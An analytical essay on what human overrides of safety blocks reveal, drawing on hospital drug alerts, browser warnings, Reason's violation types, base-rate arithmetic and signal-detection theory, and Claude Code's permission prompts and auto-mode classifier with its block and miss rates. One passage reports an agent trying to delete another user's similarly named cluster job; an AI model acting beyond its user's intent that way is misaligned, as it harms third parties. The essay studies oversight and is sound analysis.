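# What Human Overrides of Safety Blocks Show About the Rule and About the Human

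## What an override is and what can cause one

Automated safeguards stop or pause an action that looks dangerous, or warn about it. Hospital prescribing software warns a doctor about drugs that interact badly, a web browser shows a warning page before opening a suspicious site, and a cockpit alarm sounds when an aircraft comes too close to the ground. AI coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, ask for permission before running certain commands. In most of these systems the person in charge can go ahead anyway, and a decision to do so is called an override. Hospitals, regulators and software makers study overrides partly to learn whether the safeguard works well and whether people are using it properly, and the same record can be evidence about either.

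A hospital doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient already on an antipsychotic. Some antibiotics and some antipsychotics lengthen the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram (ECG), and a long QT interval can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. The prescribing software shows a warning, but the doctor dismisses it and the order goes through.

A doctor may override a drug interaction alert because an ECG is already arranged for the next morning, because the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or because this was the tenth order in a row and the doctor had stopped looking. The click is the same in each case, so it doesn't show the reason. Asking for one only partly helps. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* reports that the most common entries in the US Veterans Affairs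 hospitals it covered were "patient has been taking combination", "patient being monitored" and "no reason provided".

Van der Sijs (2009) took up the subject in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* after doctors at her Rotterdam hospital admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts. She divides a doctor's response to an alert into four steps: reading it, understanding it, weighing it against the drug's benefits, and pressing the intended button. An override can result from a failure at any of these steps, or from no failure at all. It reflects a judgment about the alert's content only if the doctor got as far as the weighing.

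### Blocks, valid and false

A *block* is any automated step that stops, pauses or warns against an action. An *override* is a person's decision to go ahead despite a block, including approving an action the system had paused. The *operator* is the person who makes that decision, such as a doctor, a pilot or someone using a laptop.

People can still disagree about what counts as an override. A doctor may drop an order when the alert appears and enter it again an hour later. So many doctors did this that *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* also counts as an override an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours.

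A *hard stop* is a block that the operator cannot override alone. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a doctor may be able to override a hard stop after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist, whereas a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgment. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" much more loosely, for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. Designers have a good reason not to make every block a hard stop. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an alert that was nearly a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

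A block is a *valid block* if the action should have been stopped in that case, and a *false block* if it should have gone ahead. An accurate warning can therefore still be a false block. Van der Sijs calls an alert "appropriate" if it is correct and current for the patient, but adds that doctors may still not find it useful. The QT warning is accurate for any patient on two drugs that lengthen the interval. But if the doctor had good grounds for the combination and had ordered the ECG, canceling the prescription would have been a mistake, so the warning was a false block.

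The patient's outcome does not show whether a block was valid either. People can override a valid block without harming the patient, much as a driver can run a red light without hitting anyone. They can also cause harm by obeying a false one. Van der Sijs points out that changing a prescription because of an alert can itself be a medication error.

A block is one application of a rule, and the rule is the standing instruction behind it. Hale, Borys and Adams observe in *Safety regulation* that almost all rules have exceptions, and that the more closely a rule specifies what to do, the more cases it will not fit. Rules in software are about as specific as rules get, so a single false block is weak evidence that anyone set the rule badly.

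### Five causes

Sometimes the rule is badly set. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several hospital alerts of this kind. One reminds doctors to check the medicines a new patient was taking at home, but it goes off when a doctor opens the task before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another, meant to help nurses find suicidal patients, uses a diagnosis such as depression from the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. People may override these alerts simply because they have noticed that the alerts misfire. A rule that is defensible alone can also be harmful when combined with other rules. Hale, Borys and Adams (2011) argue in *Regulatory Overload* that an extra warning about a real but minor risk may distract people from more important warnings and so raise the total risk.

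In other cases the rule is sound, but the operator has *private information*, facts about the case that the rule does not take into account. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure medication for patients with kidney disease. The doctors who overrode it mostly chose reasons such as repeating the measurement or talking to the patient first, which suggests that they had read the recommendation and had a clinical reason to wait. Information is no longer private once software can read it, and a rule that still leaves it out is badly set. For example, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses evidence that a patient tolerates a drug to pick out false allergy alerts.

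Operators may also have the same facts as the rule's designers and disagree about what a delay costs. Write *p* for the chance that the action does harm, *H* for the size of the harm and *D* for the cost of stopping. Going ahead makes sense when

*p* × *H* < *D*.

Here both sides accept the same *p* and differ over *H* or *D*, whereas private information typically changes *p*. A doctor with a deteriorating patient will put *D* high, a safety committee that meets once a month will probably put it lower, and more data about the patient won't resolve their disagreement.

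Operators also override blocks without weighing whether they should. They may be hurried or tired, or may have seen the same signal so often that they respond to it less, which psychologists call *habituation*. *Alert fatigue* is the broader term for paying less attention to blocks because there are too many of them, whether through workload or habituation. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* quotes a prescriber at an English hospital who described entering a whole stack of drugs and reaching the point where "you are clicking without sometimes looking". The same prescriber had also made the opposite mistake of forgetting to switch on the override, so a patient's potassium replacement was never prescribed.

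Tiredness affects compliance even with rules that involve no software. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Safety not guaranteed* reports hospital data in which hand-washing compliance fell from 42.6 percent in the first hour of a 12-hour shift to 34.8 percent in the last, though the rule stayed the same. Compliance fell faster on intense shifts and rose again after time off.

The remaining cause is the influence of colleagues. A new nurse or engineer learns from them that everybody clicks past a particular block, and does the same even when rested, attentive and well-meaning. *Normalization of deviance* is a group's gradual acceptance of a departure from the rules because earlier departures did no visible harm. Snook's "practical drift" is a closely related idea, which ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures".

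These causes can combine. A badly set rule can produce so many false blocks that an operator gets used to clicking past them, and then clicks past a valid block from a different rule. An operator who dismisses a false block without reading it is right by luck. Whether an override was correct is therefore a separate question from why it happened, and evidence that answers one may not answer the other.

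### Reason's kinds of violation

Psychologists classified rule-breaking by its causes before anyone kept logs of dismissed alerts. The best-known scheme is James Reason's, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*. In his scheme, violations are usually deliberate departures from safety rules by people who intend no harm. Pressing the wrong button is therefore an error, not a violation, although it appears in a log as an override.

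*Routine* violations are corner-cutting. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people make across a city park when they leave the paths to take a shorter way to the bus stop. They are common where people are rarely punished for breaking rules or rewarded for following them. *Optimizing* violations serve a personal goal besides the task, often excitement, as when a bored ship's officer passes close to another vessel to show off his handling. *Situational* violations happen when following the rules would make the job difficult or impossible. Reason adds *exceptional* violations, which happen in rare or novel emergencies, as when a pipeline inspector sees a colleague collapse in a pit of poisonous gas and jumps in after him despite his training.

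Situational violations matter most for overrides, because the fault starts in the rule or the workplace. Reason explains that after each accident, rule writers forbid the actions that contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years, while the range that the work requires may not. British Rail, for instance, forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But on some wagons the coupling shackle was too short to connect unless the buffers were squeezed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so the immediate way to do the job was to break the rule. Shunters died between the wagons every year. Reason comments that the violation need not hurt anyone, but an error made during it can kill.

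He also notes that one kind turns into another. People first break the rule because they must, then discover that the forbidden way is easier, and it becomes a habit. The entries in an override log would look the same throughout, even though the cause had moved from the rule to the person.

Reason then classifies actions by whether the person followed the rule and whether the rule was good. In 1988, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform, the emergency procedure sent the crew to gather near the galley, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who complied died. Reason calls this *mispliance*, mistaken compliance with a bad rule. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the water and survived, which he calls a *correct violation*. His example of *misvention*, the mistaken circumvention of a good rule, is the operators at Chernobyl who shut down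 one safety system after another. The scheme is useful, but its labels are easier to apply afterwards. Reason ties correctness to how accurately a person perceived the hazard, yet he concedes that in his military examples usually only the outcome of the battle determines whether a violation was correct, so an override judged correct because it turned out well may have been a guess.

### Two views of a broken rule

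How managers interpret a breach depends on what they think rules are. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two views. On the top-down view, rules are fixed limits on what operators may do, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. On the bottom-up view, operators are the experts, rules are local and changing, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to varied real situations. Managers can then learn from a breach, since it may show where the rule does not fit the work.

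Neither the top-down nor the bottom-up view of rules is safe alone. *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) reproduces Hale and Borys's list of their strengths and weaknesses. Top-down managers tend to meet every exception with another rule, and they revise existing rules only after an accident or a large change in the work. Bottom-up practice leaves little in writing, so it is hard for novices to learn and for regulators to check. It also leaves unclear, as an override does, whether people who depart from a procedure know enough to vary it safely or merely distrust rules. Hale and Borys want to combine the two views, with continuous monitoring and adaptation of rules at the center of safety management.

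### Two costly misreadings

A manager who assumes that overrides reflect expert judgment that a rule is wrong may loosen a sound rule. The override rate is the share of all blocks that operators override. Van der Sijs warns that a high rate can lead a hospital to switch off a whole group of alerts, including the relevant ones.

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) looked for drug alerts that a hospital could safely turn off. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, they showed 24 frequently overridden alerts to 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists and asked about each one. All 24 respondents never agreed that any one alert could safely be turned off throughout the hospital, and the highest agreement was 13 of 24. Departments differed in how well their doctors knew the drugs and in how routinely they monitored patients, so an alert that is superfluous on one ward may be needed on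 another. Still, the more often doctors overrode an alert, the more respondents wanted to turn it off.

The opposite mistake is to blame a person for a bad rule. Disciplining a shunter, for example, does not fix a shackle that is too short. Reason reports that nearly 70 percent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry traced back to procedures that were wrong, unworkable, out of date or impossible to find. He also describes a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform that tested two explanations of rule-breaking. A model based on supervision and punishment explained 20 percent of the variation in violations, while one based on people's expectations, opportunities, sense of their own skill and quality of planning explained 64 percent. The 64 percent is probably too high, because "expectation" includes people's own estimates of how likely they are to break the rule, which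 is close to what the model was meant to predict. The low figure for supervision and punishment is harder to dismiss.

Blame also deprives managers of the information they need to fix the rule. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues interviewed twelve members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted. In 22 of them, the crews had invented a routine. One, which was harmless and within the rules, was to put all the information needed to request training terrain on a single page, because such requests took at least two weeks of paperwork. Twelve of the routines broke a rule. The researchers scored three of these as slightly increasing the safety risk and two as reducing it. The squadron was chosen for its inventiveness and the scores rest on its members' own accounts, so the results don't prove that such departures are mostly harmless. The air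 force insisted on compliance, and in nine cases the crews hid the routine from everyone outside the unit. Nobody had tested any of the 22 routines for new risks, and none had become part of the rules.

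## What an override rate can and cannot prove

People trying to avoid both misreadings usually start with the override rate, because the software already counts the clicks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its permission prompts. The agent may be asking about too many harmless commands, or users may be approving dangerous ones without checking. The rate is compatible with either explanation, as some simple arithmetic shows.

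### One equation with three unknowns

Let *π* be the validity of the blocks, meaning the share of them that are valid. Let *m* be the chance that an operator overrides a valid block, which is a mistake, and *c* the chance that an operator overrides a false block, which is correct. Overrides of valid blocks then make up *π* × *m* of all blocks, and overrides of false blocks make up (1 − *π*) × *c*. The override rate *r* is the sum:

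*r* = *πm* + (1 − *π*)*c*.

An ordinary log records the override rate *r*, but not the share of warnings that are valid or the rates at which people override valid and false warnings. Many combinations of these three numbers give the same *r*. Suppose one hospital alert is valid only 5 percent of the time, and its discerning doctors override 20 percent of the valid warnings and 97 percent of the false ones. Another alert is valid half the time, but its careless doctors override 89 percent of the valid warnings and 97 percent of the false ones. Both alerts have an override rate of about 93 percent.

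| Per 1,000 alerts | Noisy alert, discerning doctors | Sound alert, careless doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts | 50 | 500 |
| Valid alerts overridden | 10 | 445 |
| False alerts overridden | 922 | 485 |
| All overrides | 932 | 930 |

Both hospitals would report an override rate of 93 percent, but doctors would be overriding a valid warning in 1 percent of all noisy alerts and 44.5 percent of all sound ones. If a committee relaxed both alerts because of their override rates, it would do little harm in the hospital with the noisy alert and a great deal in the other.

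If operators override 93 percent of blocks, they heed the other 7 percent, so at most 7 percent of blocks can have stopped an action that deserved it. If *π*, the share of blocks that are valid, has also been measured, the override rate can put a lower bound on *m*, the share of valid blocks that operators override. When half of all blocks are valid, overrides of false blocks can account for at most 50 of the 93 percentage points. At least 43 must be overrides of valid blocks, so *m* is at least 86 percent. But if only 5 percent of blocks are valid, *m* could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

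Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later approval rate of 97 percent and argues that a rate so high suggests reflexive clicking. That doesn't follow from the rate alone, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent of the commands were harmless. The company has better evidence from a planted danger, a block known to be valid and inserted to see whether the operator heeds it. Only 13.6 percent of its paid testers refused the dangerous command, which makes *m* about 0.86. If ordinary users also refuse 13.6 percent of valid prompts, at most about 22 percent of real prompts can be valid, because users refuse only 3 percent of all prompts.

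### What a single override adds

Before anyone responds to a block, the odds that it is false are (1 − *π*) to *π*. Among the blocks that operators override, the odds are (1 − *π*)*c* to *πm*. So an override multiplies the odds that the block was false by *c*/*m*, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

odds after the override = odds before × *c*/*m*.

For the noisy alert, the ratio is 0.97/0.20, or 4.85. The odds that an alert is false rise from 19 to 1 to about 92 to 1, so the probability rises from 95 percent to almost 99 percent. For the sound alert, the ratio is 0.97/0.89, or 1.09, and the probability rises from 50 percent to 52 percent. Those doctors' overrides provide almost no evidence about the rule, however many accumulate in the log. Approvals by Anthropic's testers would have been little better as evidence. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, an *m* of 0.86 means an approval multiplies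 the odds by at most 1.16.

Even for the noisy alert, most of the confidence that an overridden warning was false comes from *π*. Because 95 percent of the warnings are false, we could be almost as confident without knowing what the doctor did. The rare cases in which the discerning doctors obey are much more informative, because they raise the probability that the alert was valid from 5 percent to 58 percent. A hospital that studies only its overrides misses this information.

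### Why accurate detectors raise false alarms

A low *π* may mean only that the danger is rare, not that the rule is bad. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains this with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy ones. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also gives a positive result for 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. The fallacy is forgetting the *base rate*, which is the frequency of the condition in the whole population.

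Axelsson then applies the calculation to software that looks for intruders in a computer network. He assumes a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from attacks. If the software catches every attack and misfires on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it misfires on one in 1,000, about 98 percent are false, and Axelsson expects that nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

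Coding agents face the same problem. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides which of the agent's actions to block. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of dangerous ones, though the second figure rests on only 52 real cases. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so roughly five blocks in six would be false. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, 98 percent of the same classifier's blocks would be false.

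Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this effect deliberately. Their alarm for a simulated chemical plant caught 80 percent of faulty products and also went off for 40 percent of good ones. By making faults more or less common, they varied the share of alarms that were correct from 10 to 90 percent without changing the alarm.

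The base rate can depend on the operator too. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* argues that skilled people usually get warnings of lower diagnostic value, because they prevent many of the events that the warnings are meant to detect. Take a cockpit warning that detects 90 percent of dangerous approaches and misfires on 5 percent of safe ones. Two-thirds of the warnings are valid for a pilot who makes a dangerous approach one time in ten, but only 15 percent are valid for a pilot who makes one in a hundred. The better pilot might therefore override a far larger share of warnings, and a manager who ranked pilots by override rate would then place the better pilot below the worse one.

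### When overriding is rational

Whether a mostly false block still deserves attention depends on what it costs to obey. The earlier comparison between the chance of harm times its size, *pH*, and the cost of stopping, *D*, gives a break-even point. If stopping prevents the harm completely, overriding is the cheaper choice when

*p* < *D*/*H*.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports an experiment with the same choice, in which subjects could pay $5 to avoid a possible $20 loss. On average, protection was worth buying only if the chance of the loss was above 25 percent.

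An operator who knows nothing about the case except that a block has appeared should use *π* as the value of *p*. The noisy alert is right 5 percent of the time, so it is worth obeying whenever the harm is more than 20 times the loss from stopping, as it often will be when a drug combination can kill. A rule can therefore be good even if it is wrong 19 times out of 20. But a block that is right half the time is not worth obeying if the harm is less than twice the loss from stopping.

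An operator without private information does best to treat all such blocks alike, heeding them all if *π* is above *D*/*H* and overriding them all if it is below. An operator who overrides every block has *m* = *c* = 1, and so a likelihood ratio of 1. The overrides then contain no information about which blocks were false, even if overriding was the best policy.

When 80 percent of alarms are right, people often follow about 80 percent of them, which psychologists call *probability matching*. If they choose which ones at random, they respond correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if they followed every alarm. Matching can also mislead anyone who reads the log. If 93 percent of blocks are false and an operator overrides a random 93 percent, the override rate equals the share of false blocks. This looks like excellent judgment, even though the operator did not distinguish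 false blocks from correct ones.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that computer users are right to dismiss warnings and choose weak passwords, which security experts have often called lazy. Advice that lowers the chance of a harm *H* by Δ*p* is worth following only if the effort is less than Δ*p* × *H*. Everybody has to make the effort, usually every day, to protect the few who would have become victims. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, then even advice that eliminated the attack would have to take each user less than one second a day.

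Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. He estimates that it catches 0.37 percent of users a year. Assuming again that each victim loses ten hours, the expected loss is 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day to avoid that loss would take 365 minutes a year.

Herley could find no evidence that a certificate warning, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity, had ever saved a user from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or did not match, so *π* was close to zero and clicking through was rational. But he also observes that attackers preferred to go without certificates rather than risk the warning, and he accepts that browsers can't simply dispense with certificates. A block can be false nearly every time because it deters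 the people it was built to stop.

Herley goes further and infers a decision from users' behavior, writing that they "have decided that the cost is far too great for the benefit offered." His calculations support his argument better than this inference does. People who clicked through warnings from habit, without deciding anything, would behave the same way, and researchers who infer goals from choices have proved that preferences cannot be distinguished from errors by behavior alone.

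A more serious objection is that the harm often falls on somebody else. Herley reports that US banks absorbed almost all losses from online fraud, and that federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. That gives customers more reason to ignore security advice, but the bank still loses the money. Suppose stopping costs an operator $5, while going ahead might cost the operator $50 and other people $950. The operator gains on average by overriding whenever the chance of harm is below 10 percent. If everyone's losses count, overriding is worthwhile only when the chance is below 0.5 percent. Between those two figures, the operator still gains on average, but the expected loss to everyone combined is more than the $5 saved.

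Herley answers this objection for phishing. He puts direct losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, so advice that takes more than about 2.6 minutes a year isn't worth the time even if users bear the whole loss. The objection is much stronger in a hospital, where the doctor saves a minute and the patient takes the risk. It also applies to coding agents. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent told to cancel the user's job on a shared computer cluster tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks this partly because the job could belong to someone else, who would have no say in whether the user approved the deletion.

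### Sensitivity and threshold

Designers who want fewer false blocks can build a better detector or make the existing one less ready to fire. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. In its standard form, a detector gives each event a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a *threshold*. Dangerous events score higher on average than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width,

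*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of dangerous events that set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of safe events that do, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The simulated plant's alarm, with rates of 80 and 40 percent, has a *d′* of 1.09. Moving the threshold changes both rates in the same direction and leaves *d′* where it was, so a designer who only moves the threshold must accept more missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

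Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, and the full system blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and misses 17 percent of dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage raises *d′* from about 2.9 to about 3.6, so the classifier is better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones and also blocks less often. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1 percent of the filter's blocks would stop a dangerous action, compared with 17 percent of the full system's.

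The best threshold depends on the base rate and the cost of each kind of error. With the stakes in Ugarov and colleagues' experiment and a one-in-ten chance of loss, an extra percentage point of false alarms costs a subject 4.5 cents on average, while an extra point of misses costs 1.5 cents. But when losses were unlikely, subjects didn't sufficiently reduce what they would pay for a warning as false alarms became more costly. The researchers suspect that people don't distinguish the two kinds of error.

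A threshold that looks cautious can also backfire, because operators adapt to it. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) warn that frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore a detector, leaving them worse off than with a less sensitive one. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of dangers, but operators override 60 percent of its valid alarms. It prevents 38 percent of the harm. If a second detector catches only 80 percent of dangers, but operators override 20 percent of its valid alarms, it prevents 64 percent.

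The operator is in effect a second detector, deciding which blocks to take seriously, so the same theory applies. Heeding a valid block is a hit, and heeding a false one is a false alarm. The discerning doctors have a *d′* of about 2.7 and the careless ones about 0.65. But a low *c*/*m* does not always mean poor discrimination. If the discerning doctors became so busy that they heeded only one false alert in 1,000, but could still tell valid alerts from false ones equally well, they would override 64 percent of the valid alerts, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 4.85 to about 1.6. These doctors might benefit from more time but would gain little from more training in drug interactions.

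### Relying on silence

Override logs don't record what happens when no alarm sounds. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which is taking no precautions because the system is silent. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence correctly indicates safety. When danger is rare, silence is nearly always right, even if most alarms are false. In the example with one dangerous action in 1,000, only about 17 of the 99,500 actions that auto mode lets through would be dangerous.

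A doctor may therefore override nearly every interaction alert and still count on the software to catch an interaction they have forgotten. If a hospital took the override rate as proof that nobody used the alerts and switched them off, that doctor would still take the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no interaction, even though the software would no longer warn of one. Manzey and colleagues cite conflicting experimental results on how far false alarms weaken reliance as well as compliance.

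### Measuring the unknowns

Investigators can calculate *r* from logs and break it down by rule, operator or time of day. To estimate *π*, they need a record of the danger that does not depend on the operator's response. In aviation, radar tracks and flight data can provide one, and investigators can match them to what the crew did to estimate *m* and *c* as well. Hospitals more often ask experts to review alerts. If the experts see only overridden alerts, they can estimate only *πm*/*r*, the share of overrides that were mistakes. That share is about 1 percent for the noisy alert and 48 percent for the sound one. To estimate *π*, *m* and *c* separately, the experts would have to review heeded alerts too.

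Planted dangers measure *m* directly, and experiments that alter a warning can reveal what raises or lowers it. Operators' stated reasons do not measure any of the three, but they may help explain why *m* and *c* are high or low. Comparing outcomes with and without the freedom to override brings in *D* and *H*, since it tests whether overriding valid blocks does more harm than enforcing false ones. Accident investigators usually begin with a valid block that somebody overrode, and can often reconstruct the cause in detail. They cannot estimate *m* from such cases, because heeded blocks rarely lead to an investigation.

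## Override counts in hospitals, browsers and coding agents

Researchers have counted overrides of drug interaction alerts for more than twenty years, and the rates are usually high. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, reviewed 34 studies. In the 29 that reported an override rate, it ranged from 55 to 98 percent, and in 18 of those it was 80 percent or more. The logs ranged from 85 alerts at one American hospital to 3.1 million at ten American sites, where prescribers overrode 91 percent.

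Two newer meta-analyses, which pool many studies into one average, differ by about ten percentage points. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found an override rate of 90 percent, with a confidence interval of 85 to 95. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) included 44 studies and found a rate of 79.8 percent, with an interval of 73.0 to 86.7. Neither average predicts the rate at a particular hospital well. In the 2024 analysis, *I*², the share of the variation between studies that sampling error does not explain, was 100 percent. Sampling error is tiny in logs this large, so even moderate differences between hospitals will push *I*² close to its maximum.

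Override rates vary partly because studies count overrides differently. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two studies of outpatient clinics in Massachusetts, each covering two sites, 36 months and 24,849 alerts. One reports that prescribers overrode 60 percent of the alerts, and the other reports 55 percent. The identical totals suggest that both teams used the same log. If so, prescribers' behavior cannot explain the five-point difference.

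One kind of alert can also account for most of an overall override rate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them. Nearly 80 percent of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and some of these were clearly false alarms caused by the software. For example, a doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could flag as duplicates.

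Among the other alert types, doctors overrode 97.8 percent of dose range alerts, 91.3 percent of drug allergy alerts, 64.2 percent of egg allergy alerts and about 2 percent of "stop order" alerts. All were soft stops, so doctors could have dismissed any of them. The wards produced about eight times as many alerts per drug ordered as the outpatient clinics but had a lower override rate, 93.6 percent compared with 97.8 percent.

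### Sicker patients and senior doctors

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 months in the emergency department of a large Korean teaching hospital, where 611 doctors overrode 63.8 percent of 102,887 alerts. The software showed each warning as a line of text inside the order form instead of a pop-up window. The researchers counted an override whenever a doctor completed the order without changing the item that triggered the alert, so a doctor who never noticed the warning was counted as overriding it.

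Doctors overrode 57.1 percent of alerts for patients in the most severe of five categories and 68.6 percent for those in the least severe. They may have been more careful where a mistake would do more harm. Alerts for the sickest patients may also have been valid more often, which would lower the override rate even if doctors were equally careful with everyone. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure validity, so their data fit both explanations.

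Residents, who are doctors in training, overrode 64.2 percent of their alerts, compared with 61.1 percent for fellows and 55.9 percent for faculty. This contradicts the common assumption that experienced doctors ignore alerts because they already know the information in them. However, the faculty figure is based on only 1,691 alerts, and residents may be entering orders that senior doctors have already decided on.

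### Volume, repetition and workload

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, tested whether alert fatigue contributed to high override rates in an American teaching hospital system. Over four days, 461 physicians received 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts and overrode 93 percent. With alert fatigue, physicians who received more alerts would be expected to override a larger share of them, but the number of alerts a physician received explained only 3 percent of the variation in override rates, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41). The researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute.

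This conclusion is too strong. The average physician saw 1.3 of these alerts a day, so few can have seen many, and a rate of 93 percent has little room to rise. A correlation of that size would have been clearly significant across 461 physicians, so the calculation probably used only about two dozen data points. Comparing physicians also cannot reveal fatigue that they all share.

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, by contrast, finds that the override rate rose more among doctors who received more alerts. The study covers a whole hospital for 18 months, with an override rate of 61.9 percent. A lower starting rate and a longer period make such a rise easier to detect, but doctors who receive many alerts may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

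Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish between two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded with information, or they might be desensitized (habituated) to the alerts. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included almost 1.3 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccination was due, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

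Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted reminders about as often as other clinicians. But acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts, too few to give a clear result.

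Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by tracking responses to six newly introduced reminders. Responses to only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, peaked early and then fell, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

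Annual visits are a poor measure of how rushed clinicians are, since a part-time clinician can have few visits and still run late all day. The test for habituation is also weak. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and if they had already grown used to reminders in general, acceptance of a new one might never have peaked early.

Clinicians may also be right to override a repeated alert that they have already dealt with. After overriding a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 58.4 percent after accepting the first alert. This could be fatigue, but it could equally be clinicians keeping to a decision they had already made about the patient.

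### Browser warnings

Browser makers can count far more overrides than most hospitals can, though they know less about each person. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data that Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users had agreed to share with the browser makers. They recorded 25.4 million warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, and calculated how often users clicked through to the site.

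| Share of warnings overridden | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list with very few mistakes, so nearly all of these warnings were valid. The override rate in the logs, between 7 and 23 percent, therefore approximates *m* without the need to plant any dangers. This is far below what the security experts who call users hopeless would predict.

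Certificate warnings are much harder to interpret, because legitimate sites often trigger them and Akhawe and Felt could not tell which warnings were false. They cite earlier work in which 20 percent of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning.

The 37-point gap between the browsers on certificate errors seems to reflect how persuasive their warnings were. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and took three clicks to override, while Chrome's took one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks mattered much, because Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks to override than Firefox's, yet people overrode them more often.

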